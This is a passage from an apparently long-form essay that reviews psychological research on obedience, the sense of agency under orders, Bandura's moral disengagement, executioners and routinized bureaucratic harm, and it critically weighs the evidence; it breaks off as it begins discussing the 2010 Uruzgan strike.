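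In a second experiment, with 20 women, the difference was similar, 366 ms against 424.5 ms (partial eta squared 0.49). The team also measured the N1, an electrical response in the brain about a tenth of a second after a sound. The N1 to the tone was smaller under orders, which the team took as a sign that the brain was processing the outcome less. The women rated their own responsibility at an average of 87% when they chose freely and 35% when they acted under orders. Cohen's *d*, the gap between two averages divided by a standard deviation, was 2.19, where 0.8 counts as large.

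For comparison, the experimenter sometimes pressed the woman's finger down for her. Time estimates in this condition did not differ reliably from those under orders, and Caspar and her colleagues suggest that people experience an ordered act almost as a passive movement. The responsibility ratings do not support so strong a claim, because the women gave themselves 18% of the responsibility when the experimenter moved their finger, about half of what they accepted when they obeyed an order.

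Another weakness of the experiment was that free choice always came before orders, because the team didn't want the orders to influence the free choices. If people's estimates drift upward as a session goes on, that drift, not obedience, explains some of the effect. Later studies varied the order of the conditions.

### Does the commander feel responsible instead?

If responsibility passes upward, as Milgram thought, the person who gives the order should feel more of it. Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard tested this in *Only giving orders?* (2018) with groups of three women who took turns as commander, agent and victim. The commander decided whether to order a shock, and both she and the agent earned five euro cents when she did.

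In the first experiment, with 35 women, the agents judged the delay at 437 ms when they chose freely and 487 ms when the commander chose for them (*d* = 0.73). The commanders' estimates were about the same whether they gave the orders or watched the agent decide (477 and 475 ms), and the data favoured "no difference" by about four to one. The commanders may have felt little agency only because they had spoken their orders and not pressed anything, so in a second experiment, with 31 women, they gave their orders by pressing a key. Their estimates still did not depend on whether they controlled the agent's choice.

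The commanders' own ratings did not show this pattern. In the second experiment, they rated themselves 90% responsible when the agent had to obey and 42% when the agent was free to ignore them. The paper suggests that commanders may say they feel responsible because they know they should, without actually feeling it. I would be cautious about trusting the time estimates over the ratings, because the ratings changed sensibly with the agent's freedom to refuse, while the time estimates may be insensitive to effects caused by another person's action. Caspar's 2022 study of intermediaries, who pass an order on, extends the question to longer chains of command.

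The order came from another student, who would soon be taking orders herself, and nobody gave participants a reason to believe that the shocks served more than a small payment and a psychology study. Evidently, a person's sense of agency can weaken without an impressive authority or a cause. But because participants had no cause to believe in, the results are a poor test of how someone committed to one would feel.

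Caspar and colleagues said in 2016 that their finding did not make "only obeying orders" a legitimate defence, but they suggested that the law could concentrate more on the people who give orders. If one accepts the timing measure, the 2018 results make that suggestion more pressing, because the person who chose the harm and the person who carried it out may both lack a full sense of having caused it.

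### Differences between people, and a shrinking effect

Some people seem to keep a sense of agency under orders. In *The obedient mind and the volitional brain*, Caspar, Beyer and colleagues (2021) looked for what distinguishes them. They analysed 25 people who acted as agents inside a brain scanner and 25 who did the task outside it. Orders had no average effect on temporal binding in the scanner and a small effect outside it (*d* = 0.18). Even so, people in the scanner rated themselves as much less responsible when they followed orders.

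People in the scanner varied a great deal in how orders affected their sense of agency. Those who largely kept it had relatively more activity under orders in part of the medial frontal gyrus, a region near the midline of the brain that other studies link to voluntary choice. People whose binding fell more under orders also tended to report a larger drop in responsibility, though the correlation was modest (*r* = 0.38). The team speculates that some participants were struggling to act autonomously while complying. A correlation among 25 people can only suggest this, and almost nobody disobeyed, so the study can't show whether such people are more likely to refuse.

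The authors think the effect was weaker in the scanner because the experimenter was in another room, and they compare this with the version of Milgram's experiment in which the experimenter gave orders by telephone. But the effect was also small outside the scanner, and it looks less impressive when the results for agents are compared.

| Experiment | People | How much longer the delay seemed under orders | Effect size |
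|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar and colleagues, 2016, first | 58 | 67 ms | partial eta squared 0.31 |
| Caspar and colleagues, 2016, second | 20 | 58.5 ms | partial eta squared 0.49 |
| Caspar and colleagues, 2018, first | 35 | 50 ms | *d* = 0.73 |
| Caspar and colleagues, 2018, second | 31 | 41 ms | *d* = 0.46 |
| Caspar and colleagues, 2021, outside the scanner | 25 | 16 ms | *d* = 0.18 |
| Caspar and colleagues, 2021, inside the scanner | 25 | −1 ms | none |

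Studies further down the table show smaller gaps and mostly have tighter controls. In the earliest experiments, the agent heard an instruction before acting under orders but nothing before a free choice. The second experiment of 2018 and the 2021 study included a message in both conditions. Part of the original effect may therefore have come from hearing a message at all, or from the fixed order of conditions, rather than from obedience. The studies are small and differ in other ways, so this is only a suspicion, but it is a reason to be wary of the large effects from 2016.

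### Cadets, officers and privates

Soldiers take orders every day, and this might change how it feels to act. In *The effect of military training on the sense of agency*, Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues (2020) ran the shock experiment with Belgian servicemen. Their first study compared 38 first-year officer cadets with 39 male civilian students. Half the participants took orders from a uniformed captain and the rest from a civilian scientist, but who gave the orders made no difference.

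The civilians showed the usual effect of orders (*d* = 0.61), but the junior cadets did not, and their data favoured "no difference" by about four to one. When they could choose freely, the cadets gave higher estimates than the civilians (*d* = 0.66). The team concluded that junior cadets have a weak sense of agency even when nobody tells them what to do.

The second study compared 28 new junior cadets, 30 senior cadets and 27 privates. The senior cadets and the privates had both served for about five years, but the senior cadets had spent that time training as officers who would answer for their own actions and those of their troops.

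| Group | Time estimates longer under orders? | N1 under free choice (size in microvolts) | N1 under orders (size in microvolts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior cadets | No | 10.3 | 7.7 |
| Senior cadets | Yes (*d* = 0.60) | 10.9 | 10.7 |
| Privates | No | 7.8 | 6.9 |

On the timing measure, the senior cadets resembled civilians. When they could choose freely, they showed a stronger sense of agency than the privates (*d* = 0.61), but not significantly stronger than the junior cadets (*p* = 0.078). Under orders, their brain response to the tone stayed strong and was larger than the privates' (*d* = 0.77) and the junior cadets' (*d* = 0.64). Caspar and her colleagues suggest that life as a subordinate weakens the sense of agency, and that training people to be accountable can restore it.

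The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. The team standardised each man's estimates by subtracting his own average and dividing by his own standard deviation. That removes differences in how people use the scale, but it also removes most of the information about whether a man's sense of agency was high or low overall. In the invented example, someone who estimated 380 ms in both conditions and someone who estimated 450 ms in both would each score zero, although on Caspar's theory the first has a greater sense of agency. The study shows fairly well that junior cadets and privates judged the delay about the same whether or not they were under orders, but it is an inference that their sense of agency was low in both conditions.

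The two measures also differ on which cadets are affected. Under orders, junior cadets had a weaker brain response but the same time estimates, while senior cadets had the same brain response but longer time estimates. This would be odd if both measured a single feeling of authorship. The researchers accept that the measures diverge and that nobody yet understands how they are connected.

The groups also differed in more than their training. The first-year cadets in the first study had only just begun the course, so military life is unlikely to have changed them much, and they were on average three years younger than the civilians. The senior cadets had master's degrees, whereas privates need only an elementary school certificate, and education can affect the N1. The researchers did check whether only cadets with a strong sense of agency last long enough to become seniors, but they found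 that junior cadets who stayed showed less agency than those who left. Finding out whether officer training raises the sense of agency would require following the same people through it.

### Does a weaker sense of agency cause obedience?

Caspar's theory depends on temporal binding being a measure of agency, but people can show binding without acting. In some experiments, people judged the delay between an action and its result to be shorter after only watching the action in a virtual environment, perhaps because they could predict the result. Caspar and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that it isn't a problem when the two conditions differ only in the freedom to choose. This defence is sound for the 2021 design but applies less well to the earlier experiments. Some studies have found that binding is related to how much control people report, while others have found no connection.

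Even if the measure is good, these experiments show at most that orders weaken the sense of agency, not that a weak sense of agency makes people obey. The experimenter assigned the orders, nearly everybody followed them, and participants estimated the time after pressing the key. Caspar and colleagues say they saw too little disobedience in the military study to test whether a strong sense of agency helps people resist. In the second experiment of 2018, agents in the free-choice condition could ignore the commander and did so on about a third of trials, but refusing did not reliably strengthen their sense of agency.

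A better test would be to make some people feel more responsible and see whether they obey less. Grzyb and Dolinski came close to this with 80 people. Half of them spent about eight minutes teaching the learner his syllables before testing him. The researchers expected this to make them feel partly responsible for his mistakes. Nine of the 40 who had taught him refused to go on to 150 volts, compared with four of the 40 who only tested him. This difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.13). Those who had taught him also needed more prodding (*p* = 0.025), which is some sign of reluctance. But the experiment did not measure how responsible people felt, and those who had taught the learner may simply have grown to like him.

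Giving mild shocks that participants had agreed to is very different from a killing like Meadlo's. Caspar's participants also knew they would swap roles. The experimenters could not threaten anyone, so "coercion" in these papers only means giving instructions.

A person who kills might feel that the act is his own far more than someone who gives a shock for five cents, or he might distance himself from it more. The laboratory results give little guidance even about small harms. In the 2016 experiment, women judged the delay as shorter when they took money from their partner than when they did not, which implies a stronger sense of agency. In both 2018 experiments, people judged the delay as longer when there was a shock. This result came from agents and commanders taken together in the first experiment and from agents alone in the second, but the difference in the first disappeared once the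 team corrected for the real delays.

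## How do people keep their moral standards and still do the harm?

Feeling less responsible is only one way to avoid self-blame. A soldier may accept that a killing was his own act and still think that it saved lives, or that the dead man brought it on himself. Albert Bandura, a psychologist at Stanford University, brought these and several other ways together in one theory. He used the term *moral disengagement* for switching off self-blame for a harmful act without giving up one's moral standards. In *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (1999), he applies the idea to soldiers, executioners and arms dealers.

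Bandura's theory is compatible with both Milgram's explanation of obedience, that people pass responsibility to the experimenter, and Haslam and Reicher's, that they believe in the science. These are two of Bandura's eight mechanisms of moral disengagement, and one person can use both at once.

### How self-blame normally works

According to Bandura, people learn standards of right and wrong as they grow up and enforce them on themselves. They notice what they are doing, compare it with their standards, and react with pride or self-blame. They usually foresee this reaction, and expecting it restrains them. A soldier who expects to despise himself for shooting a prisoner has a reason not to shoot, even if nobody else will ever know.

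Bandura, Barbaranelli and colleagues (1996) argue in *Mechanisms of Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency* that self-blame affects behaviour only when something triggers it, and that people can prevent this. The same man can therefore treat his neighbours kindly and his prisoners cruelly without changing his moral standards. Bandura argues that military training relies on this, turning civilians into fighters by changing how they see killing while leaving their personalities and moral standards as they were.

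### Eight ways to switch it off

Bandura sorts the mechanisms by whether a person reinterprets the conduct, his own part in it, its effects or the victim. In the table below, the example of the factory foreman comes from Reichert's *Moral Disengagement and the Support for Military Force*, a review of research on the theory, and the other examples come from Bandura.

| What the person reinterprets | Mechanism | How it works | Military example |
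|---|---|---|---|
| The conduct | Moral justification | The harm serves a worthy purpose | A soldier sees himself as fighting a ruthless oppressor |
| The conduct | Euphemistic labelling | A mild word hides the harm | Soldiers "waste" people, and dead civilians are "collateral damage" |
| The conduct | Advantageous comparison | Something worse makes the harm look small | Defenders of the Vietnam War set its destruction against Communist enslavement |
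| His own part | Displacement of responsibility | The person who gave the order is the one responsible | Nazi camp commandants said they were only carrying out orders |
| His own part | Diffusion of responsibility | Many people share the act, so nobody feels responsible | A foreman in a missile factory thinks about efficient production |
| The effects | Disregard or distortion of consequences | He ignores, plays down or disbelieves the harm | The military keeps cameras off the battlefield |
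| The victim | Dehumanisation | The victim is less than human | Soldiers call the enemy "savages" |
| The victim | Attribution of blame | The victim brought it on himself | One side calls the other's act of defence the provocation |

Bandura considers the most powerful mechanisms to be the three that change how a person sees the conduct. The others only remove blame, but a man who believes he is protecting his country can also take pride in what he does and work hard to become good at it.

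Displacement of responsibility resembles Milgram's agentic state, except that Bandura doubts people in real organisations give up all responsibility. If they did, he argues, they would work only when someone told them to. He therefore distinguishes duty to one's superiors from accountability for what one does to other people, and the most useful functionaries have a strong sense of duty but feel hardly any accountability.

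He also points out that real superiors rarely accept responsibility as openly as Milgram's experimenter did. They approve harm indirectly, avoid asking questions whose answers might incriminate them, and blame overzealous subordinates if the harm becomes public. A subordinate may therefore assign responsibility to a superior who has already arranged to avoid it. At his trial, Calley said he had acted on Medina's order, and Medina denied giving it, although this doesn't show that Medina had planned in advance to shift the blame.

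Bandura concludes from a 1970 experiment by the psychologist Tilker that even a strong sense of responsibility only weakly restrains people who can't see the harm they do.

Seeing a victim as a human being can have the opposite effect to dehumanisation. Bandura's example is Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot at My Lai. Thompson saw a frightened woman carrying a baby, with another child holding on to her. He moved his helicopter into the line of fire, told his gunner to shoot at the approaching Americans if they tried to harm the villagers, and called in other aircraft to fly the villagers out. He then rescued a two-year-old boy from a ditch, explaining that he had a son at home about the same age.

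### What happens when researchers change the circumstances

In 1975 Bandura, Underwood and Fromson tested diffusion of responsibility and dehumanisation together. Participants played supervisors who could give electric shocks of varying strength to a group of problem-solvers as punishment for poor work. Nobody received the shocks, but the participants didn't know this. Some chose the strength alone and others shared the decision with a team. The researchers described the problem-solvers in humane terms to some participants, as animal-like to others, and not at all to the rest.

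Bandura reports that participants gave stronger shocks when they shared the decision or had heard the problem-solvers likened to animals, and much stronger shocks when both were true. Participants who decided alone about people described in humane terms rarely made excuses for punishing them, and all of them disapproved of it. Those who shared a decision about "animals" often justified the punishment, and participants who justified it gave stronger shocks than those who disapproved.

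The researchers also varied whether the punishment worked. In one condition it always improved the group's performance, and in the other the group usually did badly afterwards. Even when punishment worked, participants were unwilling to be harsh with people described in humane terms. When it failed, they steeply increased the punishment of people likened to animals. Bandura thinks they took the failure as further proof that these people deserved it.

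A team led by Diener tested euphemisms in the same year. People behaved more aggressively towards someone when the researchers gave the assault a harmless-sounding name than when they called it aggression.

These experiments are the best evidence that the circumstances Bandura describes make people crueller, because the researchers decided who heard which description. It is less certain that the participants' self-blame played any part. Someone who hears that a group is like animals may conclude that only harsh treatment will work on them, and give stronger shocks without any scruple to overcome. In his doctoral thesis, Webber (2014) also doubts that the earlier studies show dehumanisation causing violence. He tested this link directly by describing insects to people as either more or less similar to humans, then having them kill the insects.

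Bandura and colleagues acknowledged that early researchers had no way to measure moral disengagement. Those researchers changed the circumstances, saw behaviour change, and presumed that disengagement linked the two.

### Do people who accept more excuses do more harm?

To fill that gap, Bandura and three Italian colleagues wrote a questionnaire and gave it to 799 pupils aged 10 to 15 in four schools near Rome. The pupils rated their agreement with 32 statements, four for each mechanism, on a three-point scale. *Moral Disengagement*, a set of lecture slides, quotes some of the statements, including "Some people deserve to be treated like animals."

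Pupils with higher moral disengagement scores got into more trouble. In junior high school, the scores had a correlation of 0.45 with the delinquency pupils admitted to. They also correlated with the delinquency their mothers reported (0.27), so the link is not only due to pupils answering two questionnaires in a similar mood. The researchers then calculated the correlations separately for each of the four groups of mechanisms.

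| What the pupil reinterprets | Correlation with delinquency | Correlation with aggression |
|---|---|---|
| The conduct | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| His or her own part | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| The effects | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| The victim | 0.39 | 0.33 |

Judging by the squared correlations, delinquency shares about 18% of its variation with excuses about the conduct, but only about 4% with excuses about one's own part in it. Displacement of responsibility, the mechanism closest to Milgram's theory, belongs to the second group, which has one of the weakest links to delinquency. This may not hold for soldiers, since schoolchildren seldom fight or steal because someone in authority has told them to.

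Using factor analysis, which looks for sets of statements that people tend to answer alike, the researchers also found a single factor rather than eight mechanisms. It accounted for 16.2% of the variation in answers. The questionnaire in effect gives one score for how readily someone accepts excuses of any kind. Bandura's list helps sort what people say about harm they have done, but these data give no reason to think that eight separate processes lie behind it.

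Another statement on the questionnaire was "It is alright to beat someone who bad mouths your family." A boy who agrees may have had to talk himself out of believing that such a beating is wrong, or he may never have believed it. The theory is about the first case, but a boy gets the same score in either case.

McAlister, Bandura and Owen were partway through a national telephone survey of Americans, using randomly dialled numbers, when the attacks of 11 September 2001 took place, so they could compare people interviewed before the attacks with people interviewed afterwards. They reported in 2006 that moral disengagement was higher in the second group. People interviewed after the attacks were readier to approve of lethal means, to disown responsibility for the harm that military campaigns do, to play down civilian casualties, and to blame and dehumanise the enemy. They were also more supportive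 of military force.

The researchers, as quoted by Reichert, concluded that disengagement "completely mediated the effect of the terrorist attack". This means that once they accounted for people's disengagement scores, support for force did not differ between those interviewed before the attacks and those interviewed after. Reichert objects that this apparently strong support for the theory is only a correlation, because the study did not control for other influences.

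The questions may also produce much of the correlation. Most researchers in this field use a questionnaire called the Peace Test, on which people report how far they agree with the use of force under fifteen conditions. Anyone who accepts force under many conditions is likely to support it in a particular war, whether or not they have come to blame themselves less.

Besides, the facts had changed by 12 September. Some people who became more willing to approve of killing were presumably making excuses, while others had concluded that their country now had to defend itself. Bandura accepts that just-war principles were devised to define when force is right, but he warns that people can make almost any violence look moral. The warning is fair, but it gives no way to tell who reasoned well and who fooled themselves.

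### The people who carry out executions

Executioners resemble soldiers more closely than schoolchildren or telephone respondents do, because they help to kill people on the orders of the state. *The Role of Moral Disengagement in the Execution Process* (Osofsky, Bandura and Zimbardo, 2005) compared three groups of staff at prisons in three Southern US states. Execution teams carried out the killing, support teams comforted the families of the murder victims and of the condemned prisoner, and the third group were guards who had no part in executions. The researchers interviewed nearly 250 people, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *NEW RESOURCE* (2006).

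Staff rated their agreement with 19 statements. La Nación's *Cómo se enfrentan tareas moralmente reprochables* reproduces some of them, including that the Bible teaches that murder must be avenged and that murderers have lost the right to life because of the nature of their crimes. The execution teams were the most inclined to justify executions, disown personal responsibility and dehumanise the prisoners. The support teams rejected such views most firmly, and the uninvolved guards rejected them less firmly.

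People's roles seem to have mattered more to their disengagement than how close they were to the execution. The support teams were closer to it than the guards but disengaged less. The Death Penalty Information Center's summary, that disengagement rises the closer people are to the execution, is therefore not quite right.

In *Moral Disengagement in State Executions*, Bandura describes how prisons divided the work of strapping a prisoner down among five people. Each was responsible for one part: the left leg, the right leg, the left arm and torso, the right arm and torso, or the head. Team members told interviewers that they were doing a job for the state and that the decision to execute belonged to judges and juries. One said of the prisoners that "getting to know them makes it tough."

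The study shows that people who take part in killing hold different views from colleagues who don't, and there are at least three possible reasons. The views may make the work possible, as Bandura theorized. Doing the work may lead people to adopt the views. Or people who already believed in the death penalty may have been the ones who joined the execution team.

The last possibility is serious. Michael Osofsky had earlier interviewed 50 people who worked on death row at one prison, and Psychiatric News' *Researcher Enters Minds Of Death-Row Officers* reports that most of them chose to work there. Prison staff were not randomly assigned to the execution team, as they would have been in an experiment.

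Some evidence also suggests that the work changes people. Members of the support teams at first rejected the excuses but accepted more of them as they took part in more executions. Bandura thinks this happened because they heard the victims' families describe brutal murders. Executioners described a similar change in their feelings. One was upset by his first execution but not by the next two or three, and said of this, "It affected me that it didn't affect me."

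### Does the excuse come before the act?

In 1957 the sociologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza proposed that young delinquents mostly share ordinary values and suspend them when they want to break a rule. They had noticed that delinquents often feel guilty and often admire honest people. Sykes and Matza listed five *techniques of neutralization*:

1. Denying responsibility ("It wasn't my fault").
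2. Denying that anyone came to harm.
3. Denying the victim ("They had it coming").
4. Condemning the people who condemn you.
5. Appealing to a higher loyalty, such as loyalty to friends.

All but the fourth have close counterparts among Bandura's mechanisms. He mainly adds euphemism, comparison and the sharing of responsibility, and he also explains what the excuses switch off.

The criminologist Travis Hirschi asked whether offenders develop these techniques before they offend or afterwards, and the same question applies to Bandura's theory. Much of the evidence is what people said afterwards. Bryant and colleagues (2017), for example, analysed statements by 27 people accused of taking part in the Rwandan genocide and identified two further techniques, in which the accused pointed to their own good character or to what they and their people had suffered. People facing such a charge have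 a strong reason to say these things, whether or not they thought them during the killing.

Bandura says that people do not ordinarily do harm until they have justified it to themselves. But he also describes a gradual process in which excuses and acts alternate. People first do something mildly cruel and feel uncomfortable. As they repeat it, the discomfort fades, and they can then do something worse.

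A guard at San Quentin prison in California strapped down the legs of prisoners in 126 executions. He recalled that it never bothered him at the time, but he would think about it once he got home. Then the thoughts would go away, and eventually "it was just another job." His discomfort came after the early executions, so any excuse that removed it would have come too late to explain his part in the execution he had just worked on, but it could have made the next one easier.

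This would fit harm that people do repeatedly or in small steps, such as Milgram's 15-volt increases. It explains a soldier's first killing less well, because he has no earlier excuses of his own to build on. But he may not need any, because his organisation can supply excuses in advance. C Company already used "waste" to mean killing, and a man following an order from Medina or Calley could hold that officer responsible. Bandura retells a story from the writer Primo Levi, in which someone asked a Nazi camp commandant why the guards degraded people they were going to kill anyway. The commandant replied that it was to make things easier for the men who operated the gas chambers. If he was telling the truth, the dehumanisation was deliberate and preceded the killing.

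The measurements do not settle whether the excuses lead to the harm or follow it. Bandura and his Italian colleagues found that their model fitted the data better than some alternatives, but neither of the alternatives they describe put the delinquency before the excuses. They had questioned the children at only one time, and they warned readers to treat the causal conclusions with caution. In support of their view they cited the earlier experiments, which show a cause but did not measure disengagement. Gini, Pozzoli and Hymel (2014) pooled studies of children and teenagers and again found that those who accept more excuses are more aggressive, which makes the link more certain but does not establish its direction.

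Two experiments that Reichert reviews come closer to testing the excuses themselves. McAlister gave 73 American university students contrasting arguments about military action, which briefly changed their attitudes to force. Aquino and colleagues found in 2007 that reminding people of their moral identity tended to cancel the effect of disengagement on their reactions to war. Both results suggest that what people tell themselves beforehand matters, but the studies measured opinions, and no participant had to hurt anyone.

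### What if the person thinks the killing is right?

The anthropologist Alan Fiske and the psychologist Tage Rai make a more basic objection in their book *Virtuous Violence* (2014). They argue that people who commit violence mostly feel that it is morally right, or even required, for instance to punish a wrong or defend their group. On this view, a man who kills to avenge his friends is following his moral standards, so he has no need to disengage them.

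Bandura had already accepted part of this. He wrote in 1999 that the great threats to human welfare come mainly from deliberate acts of principle, and he ranked moral justification among the strongest mechanisms. His examples in *Selective Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency* (2002) include Osama bin Laden, who presented terrorism as a religious duty, and a minister who killed a doctor outside an abortion clinic and believed God required it. In his article on executions, he even writes that a moral purpose "enlists moral engagement in the service of the enterprise".

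Bandura still disagrees with Fiske and Rai about whether the killer also has a standard against killing that he would otherwise apply to himself. Bandura assumes that he usually does. The executioners Bandura helped to study suggest that people vary. One told the interviewers that he would stop if he felt the work went against his morals and the Bible. He seems to have consulted his standards and found that they allowed it. The colleague who preferred not to know the prisoners sounds much more like someone trying to avoid his own moral doubts. Both men would score as disengaged on the questionnaire if they agreed with the same statements.

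The criminologist Volkan Topalli found a similar limit to Sykes and Matza's theory. Their techniques apply to offenders who are attached to conventional values, but the hardened street offenders Topalli wrote about found their crimes attractive, so they had no guilt to neutralise.

Rai and two colleagues tested the objection more directly in 2017 and found that dehumanising language made people more willing to hurt strangers for money, but not as punishment for immoral behaviour. This makes sense if people need to dehumanise someone only when they would otherwise feel bad about hurting them. A person who wants to punish a wrongdoer may even need to see them as fully human, since we don't usually consider animals guilty of anything. In the 1975 experiment dehumanisation did make punishment harsher, but the punishment there was only for poor work.

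The two accounts could apply to different men in the same unit, and they call for different remedies. Bandura recommends removing euphemisms, holding leaders accountable and protecting dissent. Plain language and a clear view of the victim might restore self-blame in a soldier who has a standard against the killing but isn't applying it. They would have less effect on a soldier who thinks the killing is his duty, because somebody would first have to persuade him that it isn't.

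C Company held a memorial service for its dead the day before the My Lai massacre, and a man who went into the village to avenge his friends may have felt no need to excuse the killing. If he condemned it years later, he may have been applying a standard he had held all along, as Bandura would expect, or one he came to only after the war.

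## What do divided work and narrow technical focus do?

The prisons that Bandura described divided the work of strapping down a condemned prisoner among five people. Dividing the work can dull a person's conscience in two ways, which writers on obedience often fail to distinguish. One is diffusion of responsibility, since all five people share in the killing. The other is *narrow technical focus*, in which a person with a small job, such as fastening a buckle, concentrates on doing it correctly and may not think about what it is for.

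Divided work and narrow technical focus can each occur without the other. The members of a firing squad share the act, but each sees the prisoner and knows what is about to happen. A sniper working alone shares the act with nobody, though he can still become absorbed in calculating wind and range. Making one person answerable might change how the firing squad behaves, but it would do little for the sniper, who already knows he is responsible for the shot.

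### What Milgram saw, and the man at the switch

Milgram thought his participants became so absorbed in the technical side of the task that they lost sight of its consequences. In his 1974 book *Obedience to Authority*, he described them pronouncing the word pairs beautifully and pressing the switches with great care, and he compared them to the bomber crew in the film *Dr. Strangelove*.

In tapes of Milgram's experiments, Kaposi and Sumeghy found that fully obedient participants did the task more carelessly than those who later refused. This gives little support to Milgram's view that absorption in the task kept people going, because the careful participants should then have been the most obedient. Perhaps people focused on the next switch and neglected the rest of the procedure, but that sounds more like wanting to get it over with than like pride in good work.

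In one version of Milgram's obedience experiment, the participant only read out the questions, while another man, who was working for Milgram, pressed the shock switches. Thirty-seven of the 40 participants continued to the end, compared with 26 of 40 in the first experiment. Milgram wrote in *The Perils of Obedience* that they excused themselves by saying the man at the switch was responsible.

That version changed several things at once, though. The participant no longer touched the switch, he had a partner, and the partner obeyed without complaint. Bandura charts the result as an effect of compliant peers, which is reasonable given how far obedience fell when fellow teachers refused. To stop the shocks, the participant would also have had to leave a partner who seemed content to continue.

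In a 1974 variant of Milgram's experiment by the Australian psychologists Wesley Kilham and Leon Mann, some participants passed on the order to give a shock and others carried it out. Those who passed it on obeyed more. Bandura's explanation is that intermediaries have the easiest position in a hierarchy because they neither make the decision nor face the harm. People who carry out part of a killing can still regard someone else as the killer. The San Quentin guard who strapped down prisoners' legs told an interviewer, "I never pulled the trigger. I wasn't the executioner."

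### How routine keeps the question from coming up

In a 1973 article on massacres, Kelman described a process he called *routinization*. Anyone who has to decide whether to kill a trainload of people faces a moral question. But if an organisation breaks the operation into steps, one clerk lists the names, another books the carriages, a third fits the train into the timetable, and guards see that everyone boards. Each of them makes decisions, but only about matters such as spelling, capacity and punctuality. The clerk who books the carriages can work out correctly whether there are enough without asking where the passengers are going.

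Kelman thought routinization had two effects. People make fewer real decisions, so moral questions have fewer chances to arise. They also concentrate on the details of the job, which makes its meaning easier to avoid. The same can happen within one person's work once he has done it often enough to stop thinking about it. Routinization could therefore produce a narrow technical focus even in people who have no special love of technique.

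Hannah Arendt gave the best-known portrait of such a person in her report on Eichmann's trial in Jerusalem. She saw a diligent careerist who organised the deportation of Jews without ever thinking about what he was doing. The sociologist Zygmunt Bauman turned this into a general argument about bureaucracy in *Modernity and the Holocaust* (1989). He argued that an official in a long chain never sees the result of his work, and comes to judge himself by how well he does his job instead of by what it does to people.

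Historians have since shown that Arendt was largely wrong about Eichmann. Bettina Stangneth studied the papers and recordings from his years in Argentina, where he boasted to fellow Nazis about what he had done. Yaacov Lozowick examined Eichmann's department and found officials who understood its purpose and kept inventing ways to find more victims, rather than just following a routine.

This is a serious objection to Arendt's portrait but a weaker one to Kelman's process. Somebody has to design the steps in that process, and a committed man may well do it. The steps let him employ timetable clerks who don't share his convictions. We can't infer from the theory how many people in such a chain were committed and how many were merely busy, so we have to examine each case.

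### Commanders, intermediaries and a robot

*Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues, 2022) directly compared positions in a chain of command. In each pair of participants, one gave orders and the other received shocks. The person giving orders earned a few cents for each shock, as in Caspar's earlier experiments.

As *commander*, a participant chose freely whether to order a shock. As *intermediary*, the participant heard the experimenter say "give a shock" or "don't give a shock" and passed the instruction on by pressing a key. A member of the experimenter's team then pressed the button that delivered the shock. In some commander rounds, a mechanical device pressed the button instead. In both roles, the participant saw the victim's hand twitch on live video.

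The first study used a brain scanner and the second used electrodes on the scalp. Each role lasted sixty trials, and the experimenter told intermediaries to order a shock on thirty of their trials.

| Role | Shocks, first study (38 people) | Own responsibility | Shocks, second study (48 people) | Own responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commander of a person | 24.3 | 81% | 22.5 | 76% |
| Commander of the robot | 24.1 | 82% | 22.6 | 86% |
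| Intermediary | 24.6 | 56% | 27.5 | 56% |

Intermediaries rated themselves much less responsible than commanders did. But temporal binding was the same in all three roles in the second study, where the team could analyse it for 28 people, and the data favoured "no difference" by about 28 to one. People who had chosen the shock apparently had no stronger sense of causing it than people who had relayed it. Caspar's 2018 study of commanders found the same mismatch between ratings and time estimates, and the doubt about the timing measure applies here too.

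The scans gave some evidence that being further from the act may weaken the brain's response to a victim's pain. Caspar and colleagues compared their participants with people from an earlier study who had pressed the shock button themselves. Intermediaries showed a weaker response than people who had pressed the button by free choice (*d* = 0.69), but did not differ reliably from people who had pressed it under orders. Within the new study, there was no clear difference between the three roles, but with 23 usable scans the team could have detected only a large one.

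Ten of the forty people in the first study and ten of the 48 in the second refused to pass on some of the orders to shock. That is more than Kilham and Mann's finding that intermediaries are the most obedient people in a hierarchy would lead one to expect, and refusals were much rarer in Caspar's experiments as a whole. The comparison is loose. Nobody in the 2022 studies pressed the shock button under orders, so the intermediaries could not be compared with people who did. In the second study, the experimenter gave her orders from another room, an arrangement that also made Milgram's participants less obedient. Still, the results don't support the idea that passing on an order is always easier than carrying it out.

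Comparing commands given to a robot with commands given to a person helps separate the effect of distance from the effect of sharing blame. The commander is equally far from the victim in both cases, but can share blame only with a person. In the second study, people felt more responsible when the robot pressed the button, and their brains responded more strongly about four-tenths of a second after the shock (8.5 microvolts against 5.1). The first study found no reliable difference in responsibility. People did not order fewer shocks through the robot in either study, even if they felt more responsible. The robot also made no suggestions, so both studies are a poor model of a person approving targets that a machine has chosen.

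### A crowd of onlookers and a chain of command

Diffusion of responsibility is best known from research on bystanders. John Darley and Bibb Latané had students listen over an intercom to what sounded like another student having a seizure. Of those who thought nobody else could hear, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening.

Harm done by a military headquarters results from people doing their assigned jobs. This differs from a crowd of bystanders, who have no assigned roles and allow harm by doing nothing, even though help from any one of them would be enough. Refusing in a chain of command means breaking off work that others are waiting for, often in front of a superior.

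Bystanders and people in a chain of divided work also differ in what they know. Bystanders at an emergency have roughly the same evidence, and each looks to the others to judge how serious it is. Each person in a chain may see something different, and those further along know only what someone chose to pass on. A person at the end can then do great harm with a clear conscience, because someone earlier in the chain did not pass on the fact that would have troubled him. None of the shock experiments could show this, since every participant knew what the button did.

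### The Uruzgan strike

On 21 February 2010, American helicopters attacked three vehicles in Uruzgan province in southern Afghanistan, killing up to 23 people and injuring 12, according to U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010). The geographer Derek Gregory writes in *Under Afghan Skies (1)*, published on Geographical Imaginations, that everyone in the vehicles was a civilian. Major General Timothy McHale investigated the strike for the US command, and in *Under Afghan Skies (3)* Gregory reconstructed the night from McHale's interviews and the radio transcripts.

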